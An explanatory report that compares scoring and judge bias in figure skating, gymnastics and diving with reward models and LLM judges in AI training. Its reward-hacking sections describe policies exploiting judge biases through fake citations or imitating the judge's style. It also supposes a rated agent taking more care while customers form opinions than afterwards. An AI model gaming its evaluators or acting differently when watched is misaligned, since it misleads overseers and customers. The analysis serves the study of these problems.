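# What judged sports reveal about performers optimising against human evaluators

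## How does a performance become a score, in sport and in AI training?

In judged sports, officials decide the result wholly or largely by scoring what they see. Figure skating, artistic gymnastics and diving are the best-known Olympic examples, and others include artistic swimming, dressage and halfpipe snowboarding. Athletes in these sports spend years learning to earn higher scores from judges who make mistakes, disagree and sometimes have favourites. The federations publish scoresheets and keep rewriting the rules, which has produced a long public record of how performers respond to fallible evaluators.

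Developers of AI language models also train a performer, the model, to raise a score that stands for somebody's judgement of quality. They usually use reinforcement learning (RL), which makes the model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. The sporting record is a better guide to such models the more closely the two kinds of scoring resemble each other, and that depends mostly on how the scores are produced.

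### One figure skating score

Alysa Liu of the United States had the highest free-skating score in the women's event at the 2026 Winter Olympics, with 150.20 points. The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport worldwide, lists every mark behind that score in its official scoresheet, *Judges Details per Skater* (2026).

Liu opened with a triple flip, a jump with three turns in the air. A separate technical panel had to identify it before any judge could mark it. According to the ISU, the panel's controller and two specialists, each from a different country, identify every jump, spin and step sequence, using slow-motion replay. They also set the difficulty level of spins and steps and record falls. If the three disagree, the majority decides. On Liu's flip they added an exclamation mark, which means the take-off edge was unclear.

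The name of the jump determines its base value, the points a move earns for difficulty before anyone marks its quality. A triple flip was worth 5.30 points. A group of experts, including skaters and coaches, draws up the list of these values, which the ISU publishes every year. Such a list, together with the penalties for faults, is called a code of points.

Nine judges then each gave the flip a whole number from −5 to +5 for quality, and their marks were 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The scoring system drops one highest and one lowest mark and averages the other seven, which gives a trimmed mean of 1.71. According to the ISU's *Figure Skating Judging System*, each step on the scale is worth 10 per cent of base value in singles and pairs, so here a step was worth 0.53 points. Multiplying the trimmed mean by this step value gives a grade of execution (GOE) of 0.91, which brought the flip's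 score to 6.21.

Liu's twelve elements earned 77.74 points, with 62.94 in base value and 14.80 in GOE. The judges also marked the whole programme for composition (how it fits together), presentation (expression and response to the music) and skating skills. These component marks run from 0.25 to 10 in quarter-point steps. Liu's trimmed means were 8.96, 9.32 and 8.86. The ISU multiplies the sum of these means by a fixed factor, 2.67 in this event, to keep the components roughly in balance with the elements. This gave Liu 72.46 points for components.

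Deductions come last. Liu had none, but Adeliia Petrosian, who finished fifth in the free skate, fell on a quadruple toe loop that the technical panel also found short of full rotation. All nine judges gave the jump −5, which halved its base value of 7.60 to 3.80, and the fall took another point off her total.

So the judges' view of quality supplied 87.26 of Liu's 150.20 points, or 58 per cent. Base value still decided the order at the top. Kaori Sakamoto of Japan came second in the free skate, 2.53 points behind Liu. Sakamoto's GOE and component marks totalled 4.26 points more than Liu's, but the base value of Sakamoto's elements was 6.79 points lower. The effect of base value was starker in the men's event, where all nine judges marked down Mikhail Shaidorov's quadruple Lutz, but it still earned 8.05 points from a base of 11.50, according to the men's sheet in the ISU's *Judges Details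 per Skater* (2026). Liu's triple Salchow earned 5.59, although every judge gave it +3. Skaters and coaches can make these calculations in advance.

The values change a little each year. Slater's *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating* describes small adjustments and a new choreographic spin for the season after the Olympics, but no change to the framework.

Skating has scored this way only since 2004, following a judging scandal at the 2002 Olympics. U.S. Figure Skating's *Scoring System* still describes the older method, the 6.0 system, because many lower-level events use it. Each judge gives two marks out of six, one for technical merit and one for presentation. These marks determine how the judge ranks the skaters, and the skater whom most judges placed highest wins. Under the current system, judges mark each skater against written criteria instead of comparing skaters with each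 other.

Written criteria reduce the role of judges' opinions but don't eliminate it. Lom (2024), in *Judging by the Rules?*, compared skating with classical music competitions, where judges may argue until they agree. Lom uses the historian Theodore Porter's term "mechanical objectivity", meaning objectivity through strict adherence to rules, and cites Porter's warning that it is never complete because every rule has ambiguities. For example, nine trained judges applied the same criteria to Sakamoto's second triple flip, and their marks ranged from −1 to +2.

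### Gymnastics adds, diving multiplies

Gymnastics separates difficulty from quality more sharply. Under *Men's Artistic Gymnastics*, the 2025 to 2028 code of points of the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG), two judges at the Olympics and world championships work out a difficulty score and seven others an execution score. On every apparatus except the vault, the difficulty judges count up to eight elements, each worth from 0.1 to 1.0, and add points for certain connections and for covering the required types of movement. Each execution judge adds up deductions for faults. The scorers average the middle three of these seven totals, subtract that average from 10, and add the result to the difficulty score.

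Divers announce each dive beforehand, and every dive has a published degree of difficulty. Under World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2024), seven judges mark the dive from 0 to 10. The secretaries cancel the two highest and two lowest marks, add up the remaining three and multiply the sum by the degree of difficulty. If the remaining marks are all 7.5 and the difficulty is 2.0, the dive scores 22.5 × 2.0 = 45.0 points. The judges must disregard difficulty, which the multiplication already takes into account. World Aquatics' summary of its February 2026 rule amendments, *New Competition Regulations* (2026), lists no change to this arithmetic.

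Whether a sport adds difficulty and execution or multiplies them affects how much a judge's error changes the score. If all three counting judges in diving are half a mark too generous, the diver gains 3 points on a dive of difficulty 2.0 and 5.25 on one of difficulty 3.5. Errors in skating also grow with difficulty, because GOE is a percentage of base value. In gymnastics, where the two scores are added, an unearned tenth raises the total by a tenth whatever the routine.

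### Training a model on judgement

In reinforcement learning, a language model being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. It corresponds to the athlete in a judged sport. The classic way to train it on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe as the dominant method for aligning language models with people's preferences.

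The developer gives the policy a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax rule, and collects several answers. People then read the answers, usually in pairs, and choose the better one. As in the 6.0 system, the raters only have to make comparisons.

People are too slow and expensive to mark every answer that training requires, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, and in the standard version the gap between two numbers determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer to the second:

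P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, a one-point gap gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point gap gives about 88 per cent.

The last step is the policy update. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The cycle then repeats many times. Developers usually add a restraint, which Shan and Shao write as part of the quantity that training maximises:

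average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the policy as it was before RL. β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for that movement. Some methods skip the numerical reward and update the policy directly from the pairwise preferences.

A developer can also replace the trained reward model with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs on instruction. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the rubric reward is a weighted sum:

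r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Each *s* is the answer's score on one criterion, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The formula resembles a modern skating score, which also totals the values of items on a published list. Porter's warning applies here too. Shan and Shao stress that rubrics are written in ordinary language, and that their wording and format can change the scores.

*Autorubric* (2026), a paper on a grading framework of the same name, describes a small example. The researchers used 402 prompts, each with its own expert-written list of an average of about seven yes-or-no criteria, and set aside a fifth of the prompts for validation. A Gemini model judged the answers, which cost about $12 for the whole run of 50 training steps. The mean rubric score of the model being trained rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the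 fourth and fifth.

The main roles line up as follows.

| Judged sport | AI training | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Policy | Producing the performance |
| Judge | Human rater, reward model or LLM judge | Marking its quality |
| Code of points | Rubric | Listing what counts, and for how much |
| Federation | Reward designer | Writing the scoring rules and revising them |

The comparison is inexact in places. Skating's technical panel is most like a program that checks an answer mechanically, for instance by running code against tests. RLHF also has a layer that sport lacks, since the policy mostly performs for a model that predicts what human judges would have preferred, rather than for the judges themselves.

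### When the score stops tracking the quality

All these numbers are proxy scores, meaning scores that someone optimises, as distinct from the quality they are supposed to measure. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without raising that quality, or while lowering it. A rising score alone doesn't show whether the cause is improvement or reward hacking. The gain from 0.774 to 0.825 in *Autorubric*, for example, might reflect better answers, answers better fitted to one judge's reading of the criteria, or both. Shan and Shao treat exploiting a rubric as a form of overfitting. A rubric is one attempt to write down what good answers have in common, and a policy can become very good at satisfying that particular rubric.

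The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down when somebody starts to use it as a means of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways this happens. The sporting examples here are additions to their scheme.

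Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant and the only unavoidable one. If a score equals true quality plus random error, picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error. In a diving final where true quality and luck vary equally from diver to diver and both follow a bell curve, luck would account for half of the winner's lead over the mean score, on average. This would happen even if nobody cheated and the judges were unbiased.

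In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes performers into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, among skaters who jump triples, those with the hardest jumps might also be the best all-round skaters, because long, balanced training produces both. A federation that relies on this pattern may misjudge skaters who have trained for quadruple jumps and little else.

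Causal Goodhart arises when the person using a measure intervenes on it and breaks the link that made it informative. For example, a national team director might notice that strong divers list difficult dives and order the juniors to list harder ones. The juniors' difficulty figures would rise at once, without a matching rise in the skill those figures used to indicate.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The federation wants fine gymnastics, but the gymnast wants a medal and finds a connection between two moves that earns more than its difficulty justifies. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version that involves incentives a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

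An athlete who studies the code of points looks like a case of adversarial Goodhart. Regressional and extremal Goodhart, however, require only selection for a high score, which a policy update provides. An AI policy can therefore learn to produce outputs that exploit its judge without having anything like a gymnast's plan.

### Quality, bias and noise

A simple way to write any single mark is:

mark = quality + bias + noise

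A mark should measure the quality of a performance, but it also contains bias and noise. Bias is error in a consistent direction under some condition, such as when a judge shares the athlete's nationality. Noise is the scatter that remains. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, measured this scatter in eight sports, using results from 2013 to 2017 that included 19,111 dives and 228,420 individual marks in figure skating. Nobody can observe true quality, so they used the panel's median mark as a stand-in and treated each judge's distance from it as that judge's error.

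They found that judges disagree most about mediocre performances and less as performances approach perfection, in every sport but dressage, where disagreement grows with quality. Outside dressage, luck should therefore matter somewhat less near the top of the field than it would if disagreement were constant. However, the method can't detect a bias shared by the whole panel, because the bias shifts the median too and is counted as quality.

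For a comparison with AI, the most useful way to sort judging biases is by what they depend on. Some depend on who performs, such as biases about nationality or reputation. Others depend on when, as when late starters get higher marks than early ones. A third kind depends on what the performer chooses to do, for example if judges give better marks for quality to harder routines. This classification is the report's own, not an established one.

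A policy graded blind and in random order should learn to exploit only biases about the answer itself, a prediction that evidence can test. "Blind" means that the graders do not know which model wrote an answer. Under those conditions, biases about who performs or when add the same amount, on average, to every answer the policy might have written. A policy update responds to differences in score between answers, so these biases do not steer it. A bias in favour of long or confident answers does create such differences, and training will push the policy towards those answers.

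This expectation could be wrong for two reasons. First, graders may recognise a model by its style, and because style is part of the output, a bias about the model can become a bias about how it writes. Second, random errors can become systematic. If a human rater makes a mistake on one comparison, a reward model trained on that comparison may learn the mistake as a lasting preference and apply it to every answer it scores afterwards.

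## Do judges reward reputation and nationality?

Skating judges usually know who each skater is, which country they represent and how they did last season. The evidence mostly suggests that this knowledge affects the marks, although the effect on final scores is usually small. Nationality is easier to study than reputation because results lists often show the country of each athlete and judge, while studying reputation usually requires an experiment.

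### A known name

In *The name game*, a University of Ottawa master's thesis, Findlay (2001) showed the short programmes of 14 female skaters to judges, some of whom knew the skaters. Under the 6.0 system then in use, the judges marked technical merit and artistic impression and gave a technical base mark. They also had to identify each element and list the deductions for errors.

Skaters placed higher, on average, with judges who knew them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 20 (t = 2.43, p < 0.05). All three kinds of mark were higher for known skaters. Neither the deductions nor the judges' accuracy in identifying the elements differed significantly.

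The judges seem to have seen the same jumps and mistakes whether or not they knew the skater, but they thought the performance was better when they did. With only 14 programmes, the study could have missed a small effect on deductions.

In gymnastics, expectations can also change what judges notice. Coaches traditionally put their strongest gymnasts last in the team order, so judges expect better routines later in a team's turn. According to *The name game*, the psychologist Henning Plessner found in 1999 that these expectations influenced both what judges perceived and how they scored it.

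Skating now splits these two jobs between the technical panel and the judges. If Findlay's result still holds, this split protects the part of the score that reputation hardly affected, and reputation can still influence GOE and component marks.

Olympic results offer broader but weaker evidence. In a 2016 paper, David Waguespack and Robert Salomon placed Olympic events on a spectrum, from track and field, where officials' opinions play almost no part, to figure skating, where they decide nearly everything. According to a summary from NYU Stern, Salomon's business school, countries and individuals that persistently dominate a sport benefit from subjective judging. But success could last longer in skating than in sprinting for other reasons, such as good coaches and choreographers staying in the same few countries.

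A skater can also gain a reputation within a single event. The judges of a free skate know who led after the short programme, and results from 2006 to 2013 suggest that these rankings bias the later marks. This bias is hard to separate from ability, since the leader after one round is often the better skater.

### Comparing judges of the same performance

Researchers usually isolate national bias by comparing the marks different judges gave the same performance. Suppose a Canadian skater gets 80 points from the Canadian judge and an average of 77 from the other eight. The skater's ability can't explain the gap, because all nine judges watched the same programme.

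The judge might score everyone generously, though. If the Canadian judge gives every skater 3 points more than the other judges do, the Canadian skater gets no special favour. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, reviewed the research and warned that ignoring this leniency can seriously distort estimates of bias. Several of the studies reviewed did ignore it.

Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, allowed for leniency and for the difficulty of judging each routine. In simplified form, their model is:

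mark = panel median + (leniency + national bonus) × usual error + noise

The national bonus applies only when the judge and the gymnast share a nationality. It is measured relative to the usual error, which is the standard deviation of judges' marks around the panel's median. In men's artistic gymnastics, this error falls from 0.24 points for a routine worth 8.0 to 0.09 for one worth 9.5. A bonus of 0.5 means half the usual error at the routine's level. This scaling gives an extra tenth of a point more weight on an excellent routine, where it can decide a medal, than on a poor one, where it hardly matters.

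### The size of national bias

Heiniger and Mercier applied the model to 21 competitions, including the 2016 Olympics. The table gives the national bonus as a multiple of the usual error.

| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | No significant effect | No significant effect |
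| Trampoline | No significant effect | No significant effect |

For a men's finalist whose routine deserves 9.0, the usual error is 0.15 points, so the bonus is about 0.10 points. Judges did not significantly mark down their compatriots' closest rivals.

Individual judges varied widely around these averages. Some gave compatriots a bonus of two or three times the usual error. A few judges can also skew a national average. South Korean judges in the men's events averaged 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but one very generous Korean judge and two unusually harsh Dutch ones account for part of that gap.

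In apparatus finals, judges rarely marked gymnasts from their own country, because FIG avoids such pairings. All-around finals need too many judges to avoid this, and 330 of the 1,990 performances in them had a judge from the gymnast's country. When Heiniger and Mercier removed those judges' marks, the ranking changed in 42 per cent of the finals, but the podium changed in only one. Some of these changes probably don't reflect bias, since removing any judge's marks can reverse a close result.

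Figure skating had a bias of similar size before its scoring reform. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption* (2012) cites Zitzewitz's earlier finding that judges ranked their compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did. The standard deviation again measures how much judges usually disagree about a single performance. Researchers can reliably detect a bias this large in as few as 20 to 25 performances.

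In ski jumping, instruments measure the distance and five judges mark the style. Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* describes a study of 76,775 style marks from the 2010/11 to 2016/17 seasons. Russian judges favoured their compatriots most, by 0.22 points per jump, a large amount given that the standard deviation of judges' marks for one jump is 0.3. Norwegian and Finnish judges did not favour their compatriots. Favouritism was greater among judges from countries that score worse on an international index of perceived corruption, though this doesn't mean that anyone bribed the judges.

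In freeski halfpipe, judges give each run a mark out of 100. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, found that judges gave men from their own country 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did, and women from their own country 0.58 more. Those figures come from seasons before the sport began to drop the highest and lowest marks.

### The 2026 Winter Olympics

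Lev Akabas of Sportico, a sports business outlet, analysed the skating marks from the 2026 Winter Olympics, and the radio station KFGO reported his main results. On average, skaters got 1.93 points more from a judge of their own country than from other judges in the short programmes, and 3.34 more in the long ones. In the free dance, 14 of the 15 couples with a compatriot on the panel got an above-average score from that judge.

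Sauertieg's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* gives more of Akabas's counts. Of the 59 judges who marked skaters from their own country, 49 favoured them relative to other skaters. If each judge had been equally likely to lean either way, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million times. Judges marked compatriots in 100 performances, giving the panel's highest score in 27 and the lowest in 2. With nine judges and no national bias, each figure should be about 11.

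The effect on the results is much smaller, because one judge's marks are combined with the others'. With seven marks counting for each item, 3.34 extra points from one judge can raise a skater's score by at most 3.34 ÷ 7, or 0.48 points. That is well short of the 2.53 points between Liu and Sakamoto in the women's free skate, but it could decide a closer contest. The loudest complaints were about ice dance, where a French judge's marks for the French winners were heavily criticised.

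BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* reported the same home-country bias just before the 2018 Olympics. BuzzFeed News later put the bias at 3.9 points across all 250 performances at those Games, up from 3.4 in 17 earlier competitions. The Sportico figures look slightly lower, but the calculations may differ, so they don't show that the bias has declined.

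### What the comparison misses

Comparing judges within one panel cannot reveal a bias they all share, such as admiration for a world champion. The large datasets on nationality therefore provide little evidence about reputation, and Findlay needed judges who did not know the skaters.

The other judges may also react to a compatriot on the panel. If they raise their marks too, perhaps as part of a vote trade, the comparison understates the skater's advantage. Zitzewitz therefore also compared the scores the same skater received with and without a compatriot judge on the panel. This difference, the compatriot effect, averaged about 0.6 points on the total score in 15,159 performances under the new scoring system.

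That method has a weak point, because skaters might perform better when a compatriot is judging. For example, they are more likely to have one at home events, where they have also travelled less. Allowing for home events reduced the estimates by only about a tenth. Base values and deductions for falls did not change when a compatriot was on the panel, so the skaters were probably not skating better. GOE and all the component marks rose, and the more subjective marks generally rose more. Findlay had similarly found that reputation affected the marks for quality but not the record of errors.

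Neither method can show why a judge gives a compatriot higher marks. A Russian judge may knowingly help a Russian skater, or may sincerely prefer a style that Russian coaches teach. The judge may also have watched that skater many times and notice details that others miss, in which case the higher mark could be more accurate. Braeunig concludes that vote trading is deliberate but that other forms of national bias may be unintentional.

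A measure of quality that doesn't depend on judges would help, and diving has come closest to having one. *Measuring Sources of Bias in Diving Competitions* (2023) describes earlier work that compared judges' marks with measurements from video. Trained judges' marks agreed closely with the measurements, and the differences would have meaningfully changed the divers' order only once. National bias can be real and easy to detect even in a sport whose judges mostly get the order right.

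### What athletes can do about it

If Findlay is right, becoming better known should raise a skater's marks. But skaters usually become known by skating well, and no study appears to have measured whether publicity, a famous coach or extra appearances raise marks by themselves. Judges also don't seem to favour skaters from their own country more when those skaters are stars. Zitzewitz found that the compatriot effect was not systematically larger for skaters who had done best in their previous competition.

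Skaters could also benefit from choosing the right events. Host countries get more than their usual share of judging places, so a skater who competes at home is more likely to have a compatriot on the panel. No study appears to have checked whether skaters enter events for this reason. Many have a compatriot on the panel anyway, and the share who do rose from 53 to 69 per cent when skating enlarged its panels after the 2002 scandal.

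A more drastic step is to change federation. Skating allots judging places roughly in proportion to each country's share of performances, so a skater who moved from a small skating nation to a large one would have compatriots on the judging panel more often. A good test would compare the marks that skaters who switched got from judges of both countries before and after the move, but nobody seems to have published one.

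Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, found that ski jumpers gained no overall advantage from having a compatriot on the panel, because the other four judges gave them slightly lower marks.

Even in skating, the average compatriot effect is small. It is slightly larger than the 0.53 points a skater can gain by practising a triple flip like Liu's until every judge scores it one step higher on the quality scale.

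### When language models are the judges

An LLM judge sometimes has to mark its own answers, much as a skating judge may have to mark a compatriot. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models recognise and favour their own news summaries. Without any training for the task, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5 per cent accuracy. The researchers then trained models to recognise their own writing. The better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries.

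A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding that have checkable answers. Much of the preference was justified, since stronger models more often gave the correct answer. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially prone to prefer its own answer. Making the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this problem.

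An author's name can also sway LLM judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude score blog posts that the three models had written. Each post carried a true author label, a false one or none. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. False labels shifted the share of preference votes by up to 50 percentage points.

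LLM judges can also show national bias, though not always in favour of their own country. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models' ratings were very similar when no source was given. All four agreed less with statements when the researchers attributed them to Chinese people, particularly DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

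These experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the sizes may have changed.

A judge's bias about who wrote an answer should matter little in training. Suppose a judge gives four answers from one policy 60, 65, 70 and 75 points, then adds 5 to each because a famous model wrote them. The order and the gaps stay the same, so training still favours the same answers. Blind grading removes the bonus as well, and it is easy to arrange because the judge normally needs to see only the prompt and the answer.

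Hiding the author's name does not help when a judge is biased towards something in the text. Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, found that fake references could win over LLM judges even when the answer was no better. With such a judge, a policy that sometimes cites an eminent professor will score higher when it does, and training will make the citations more common. Self-preference can work in the same way. If a judge favours writing that resembles its own, a policy can learn to write like the judge, roughly as a skater might adopt the style of a judge's home country.

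An AI system can benefit from its reputation when evaluators can recognise it from one task to the next. For example, an AI agent might sell its services under a fixed name on a marketplace with public ratings. Good early work could earn it more generous ratings later, as a famous name does for a skater. If training rewarded the agent's total ratings over many jobs, it could learn to take more care while customers were forming an opinion of it than afterwards. Hiding the agent's name from whoever rates each job would remove that incentive. Customers could still see the average of those blind ratings when choosing whom to hire.

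## Does the order of performance change the score?

Athletes who perform late in a competition often get higher marks than those who perform early, partly because many competitions put the best athletes last. Where organisers draw the order at random, performing late still seems to help in some sports, usually by a little, but it appears to make almost no difference in men's gymnastics.

### What random draws reveal

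International figure skating events have at least two rounds. A draw decides the order of the first, so late starters should be no better, on average, than early ones. In the second round, the skaters with the best first-round scores go last, so the order reflects ability.

*Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that marks at the World and European skating championships rose steadily with starting position. Scores in the Eurovision Song Contest rose in the same way, whether juries marked each song straight away or after hearing them all. A larger follow-up (Bruine de Bruin, 2006) found that skaters who drew a late start in the first round scored better in both rounds. The advantage of a late draw can carry over because a higher score in the first round earns a later start in the second. Judges may also have kept a good first impression of those skaters.

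The draw rules out differences in ability, but it doesn't prove that the judges cause the rise. Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First* reports Bruine de Bruin's caution that people may perform better when they follow others. The skating marks probably date from the 6.0 system, under which a judge who gave an early skater 5.9 had little room to score a better skater higher.

Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, studied the apparatus finals of 18 major championships from 2009 to 2017. Each final normally has eight gymnasts, who perform in an order drawn by lot. Women's execution scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03 points for each later place, or 0.07 to 0.21 points from first to eighth. Men's scores showed no such rise. Difficulty scores did not change with starting position, so the later women were not attempting harder routines.

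Differences this small can decide a medal. In the beam final at the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor of Romania and Aly Raisman of the United States tied for third, and Raisman won the bronze because her execution score was higher. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last.

Joustra and colleagues suggest that order affects women's scores because their judges also mark artistry, which leaves more room for opinion. Women might also perform better when they know what score they need. But the difference between the sexes could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

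Newer results for men are similar. In *Start order and medal outcomes*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) examined men's apparatus finals at three Olympics and nine world championships. Starting position had little effect except on the pommel horse, where gymnasts in the second half of the starting order got higher execution scores and won more medals. With six apparatus tested, this one result could easily be a coincidence.

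Going first can also be an advantage. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off* favour the first dish they taste in a blind test.

### Does the previous performer matter?

A strong performance might also affect the next performer's mark. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) found in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics scored higher after a high-scoring gymnast and lower after a low-scoring one. Psychologists call this assimilation. Slate (2012) put the effect at up to two-tenths of a point.

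Damisch and colleagues also ran experiments that varied whether two consecutive gymnasts seemed to come from the same country. Judges' marks for the second gymnast moved towards the first gymnast's score when the countries matched, and away from it (an effect called contrast) when they differed.

The Olympic result has a serious weakness, because the starting order was not random. Suppose eight gymnasts deserve scores of 8.0, 8.2 and so on up to 9.4, and the organisers seed them from weakest to strongest. High scores would then follow high scores, and a researcher would find a perfect correlation between neighbouring scores even if the judges had marked everyone correctly. The scores would also rise through the event, just as they would if judges favoured late starters.

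Kurt Rotthoff looked for both effects in the qualifying rounds of two world championships that had no team competition. In the 2009 results, one gymnast's score did not affect the next, but gymnasts in the first of the day's four sessions scored lower than the rest. Scores did not differ among the other three sessions.

In the 2013 results, Rotthoff (2020), in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, again found no effect of the previous gymnast. Later gymnasts scored higher, but this advantage disappeared once Rotthoff controlled for the difficulty of their routines. Gymnasts in the first session no longer scored lower, and there was weak evidence that women in the last session did.

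Qualifying rounds are an imperfect test, though, because their order is only partly random. Callahan, Mulholland and Rotthoff (2016), in *Cultural Bias*, explain that the 2009 draw gave each country its starting places, and the country then assigned its gymnasts to them. Joustra and colleagues object that teams could still put their best gymnasts in the places they preferred. If teams saved their stronger gymnasts for later, that would explain why the advantage of performing late in 2013 disappeared when Rotthoff controlled for difficulty. In the randomly ordered finals they studied, Joustra and colleagues found no effect of the previous gymnast for either sex, which makes assimilation in elite gymnastics doubtful.

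In diving, the evidence points to contrast instead. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, studied 3,872 marks from the 2012 and 2016 Olympics. Within a round, pairs tended to score lower when the pair before them had dived well. The correlation between neighbouring marks was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six of the eight events and zero in the other two. When all rounds were pooled, high marks tended to follow high marks, but only because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and get lower marks for them.

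Those figures probably overstate the contrast. In a round of only eight dives, the dives next to the best one always score lower, so even perfectly fair marks would produce a slightly negative correlation, averaging roughly −0.1. Each final also has only one draw, which sets the order of the pairs for every round. If it happens to put strong pairs next to weak ones, the same pattern appears in every round and in every judge's marks.

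### Why judges may hold back at the start

*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) offers an explanation called calibration. Suppose a judge can rate routines as poor, average or good, and the first gymnast performs well. If the judge says "good" and the next gymnast is far better, two very different routines will get the same rating. "Average" is safer because it leaves room to rate later routines higher or lower.

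Judges avoid extreme scores until they have seen enough performances to know the range. This lowers the scores of good early performers and raises those of bad ones. In two experiments, one with students and one with professors, the judges graded videos of oral exams in different orders. Good exams never got an A when graded first, but got one 11.5 per cent of the time when graded fifth. Poor exams failed 22.4 per cent of the time when graded first and 30.6 per cent when graded fifth.

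Judges might instead be comparing each performance with earlier ones. To separate the two explanations, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012), in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, showed 41 people a single gymnastics routine. Those who expected to judge only that routine called it "good" or "bad" 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who expected to judge eight. Nobody had seen an earlier routine, so the difference must come from how many they expected to judge.

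Calibration fits some of the sporting evidence. Nearly everyone in an elite final performs well, so judges' early caution would lower most of the early scores. It could also explain the penalty for the first session in 2009. Calibration fits the skating results less well, because judges should finish calibrating after about ten performances, but Bruine de Bruin found that scores rose steadily. Waiting until the end to give marks should also reduce the order effect, and did in one early experiment, but Eurovision juries who waited still favoured later songs. Bruine de Bruin suggests that jurors form their impressions as they go, regardless of when they write down the scores.

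If the problem is that judges are uncertain about the range of performances, showing them the range in advance should solve it. *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations* (Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach, 2015) tested this with 57 handball coaches. Each coach graded 20 videos of children in a talent test, either on a dribbling course or in a short floor exercise. Some coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test. The table shows how often coaches gave the highest or lowest possible grade.

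| Test | Saw the range first? | First ten videos | Last ten videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dribbling | No | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Dribbling | Yes | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Floor exercise | No | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Floor exercise | Yes | 11.5% | 10.8% |

The preview removed the early caution, but the numbers are small. The 1.3 per cent is two grades out of 150. When the researchers also counted the second-highest and second-lowest grades as extreme, the floor exercise showed no early caution even without a preview. They measured only how often coaches used extreme grades, so the experiment can't show that the grades became more accurate.

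Elite gymnastics judges may already have something like this preview. According to Rotthoff, they have usually seen most of the routines before, at earlier competitions or in warm-ups. That may be one reason order effects in gymnastics are small.

### Saving the best until last

Coaches have long believed that gymnasts score better when they perform late. In team competitions they usually order their gymnasts from lowest expected score to highest, according to Callahan and colleagues. JYI's *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (2017) quotes Don Peters, a head coach at the 1984 Olympics, who called last "the best possible place" in a line-up. The calibration account supports this order, because judges' early caution helps the weakest gymnast and their later readiness to give top marks helps the strongest. Judges also expect better routines later in a team's turn, which may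 help.

College Gym News' *Data Deep Dive* examined line-ups of six in American college gymnastics in 2023 and 2024. Scores generally rose from the first gymnast in a line-up to the last, and nobody who went second on the vault got a perfect 10. But when gymnasts moved one place earlier in mid-season, the most common result was no change in their rank within the team. This suggests that much of the rise comes from coaches putting their best gymnasts last, although judges may also have remembered who the best gymnasts were.

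Drawing lots for the order of individual athletes prevents coaches from choosing it. FIG does this for apparatus finals, but it does not randomise the order in the team or all-around competitions. If a draw only assigns places to countries, coaches can still choose which athlete fills each place.

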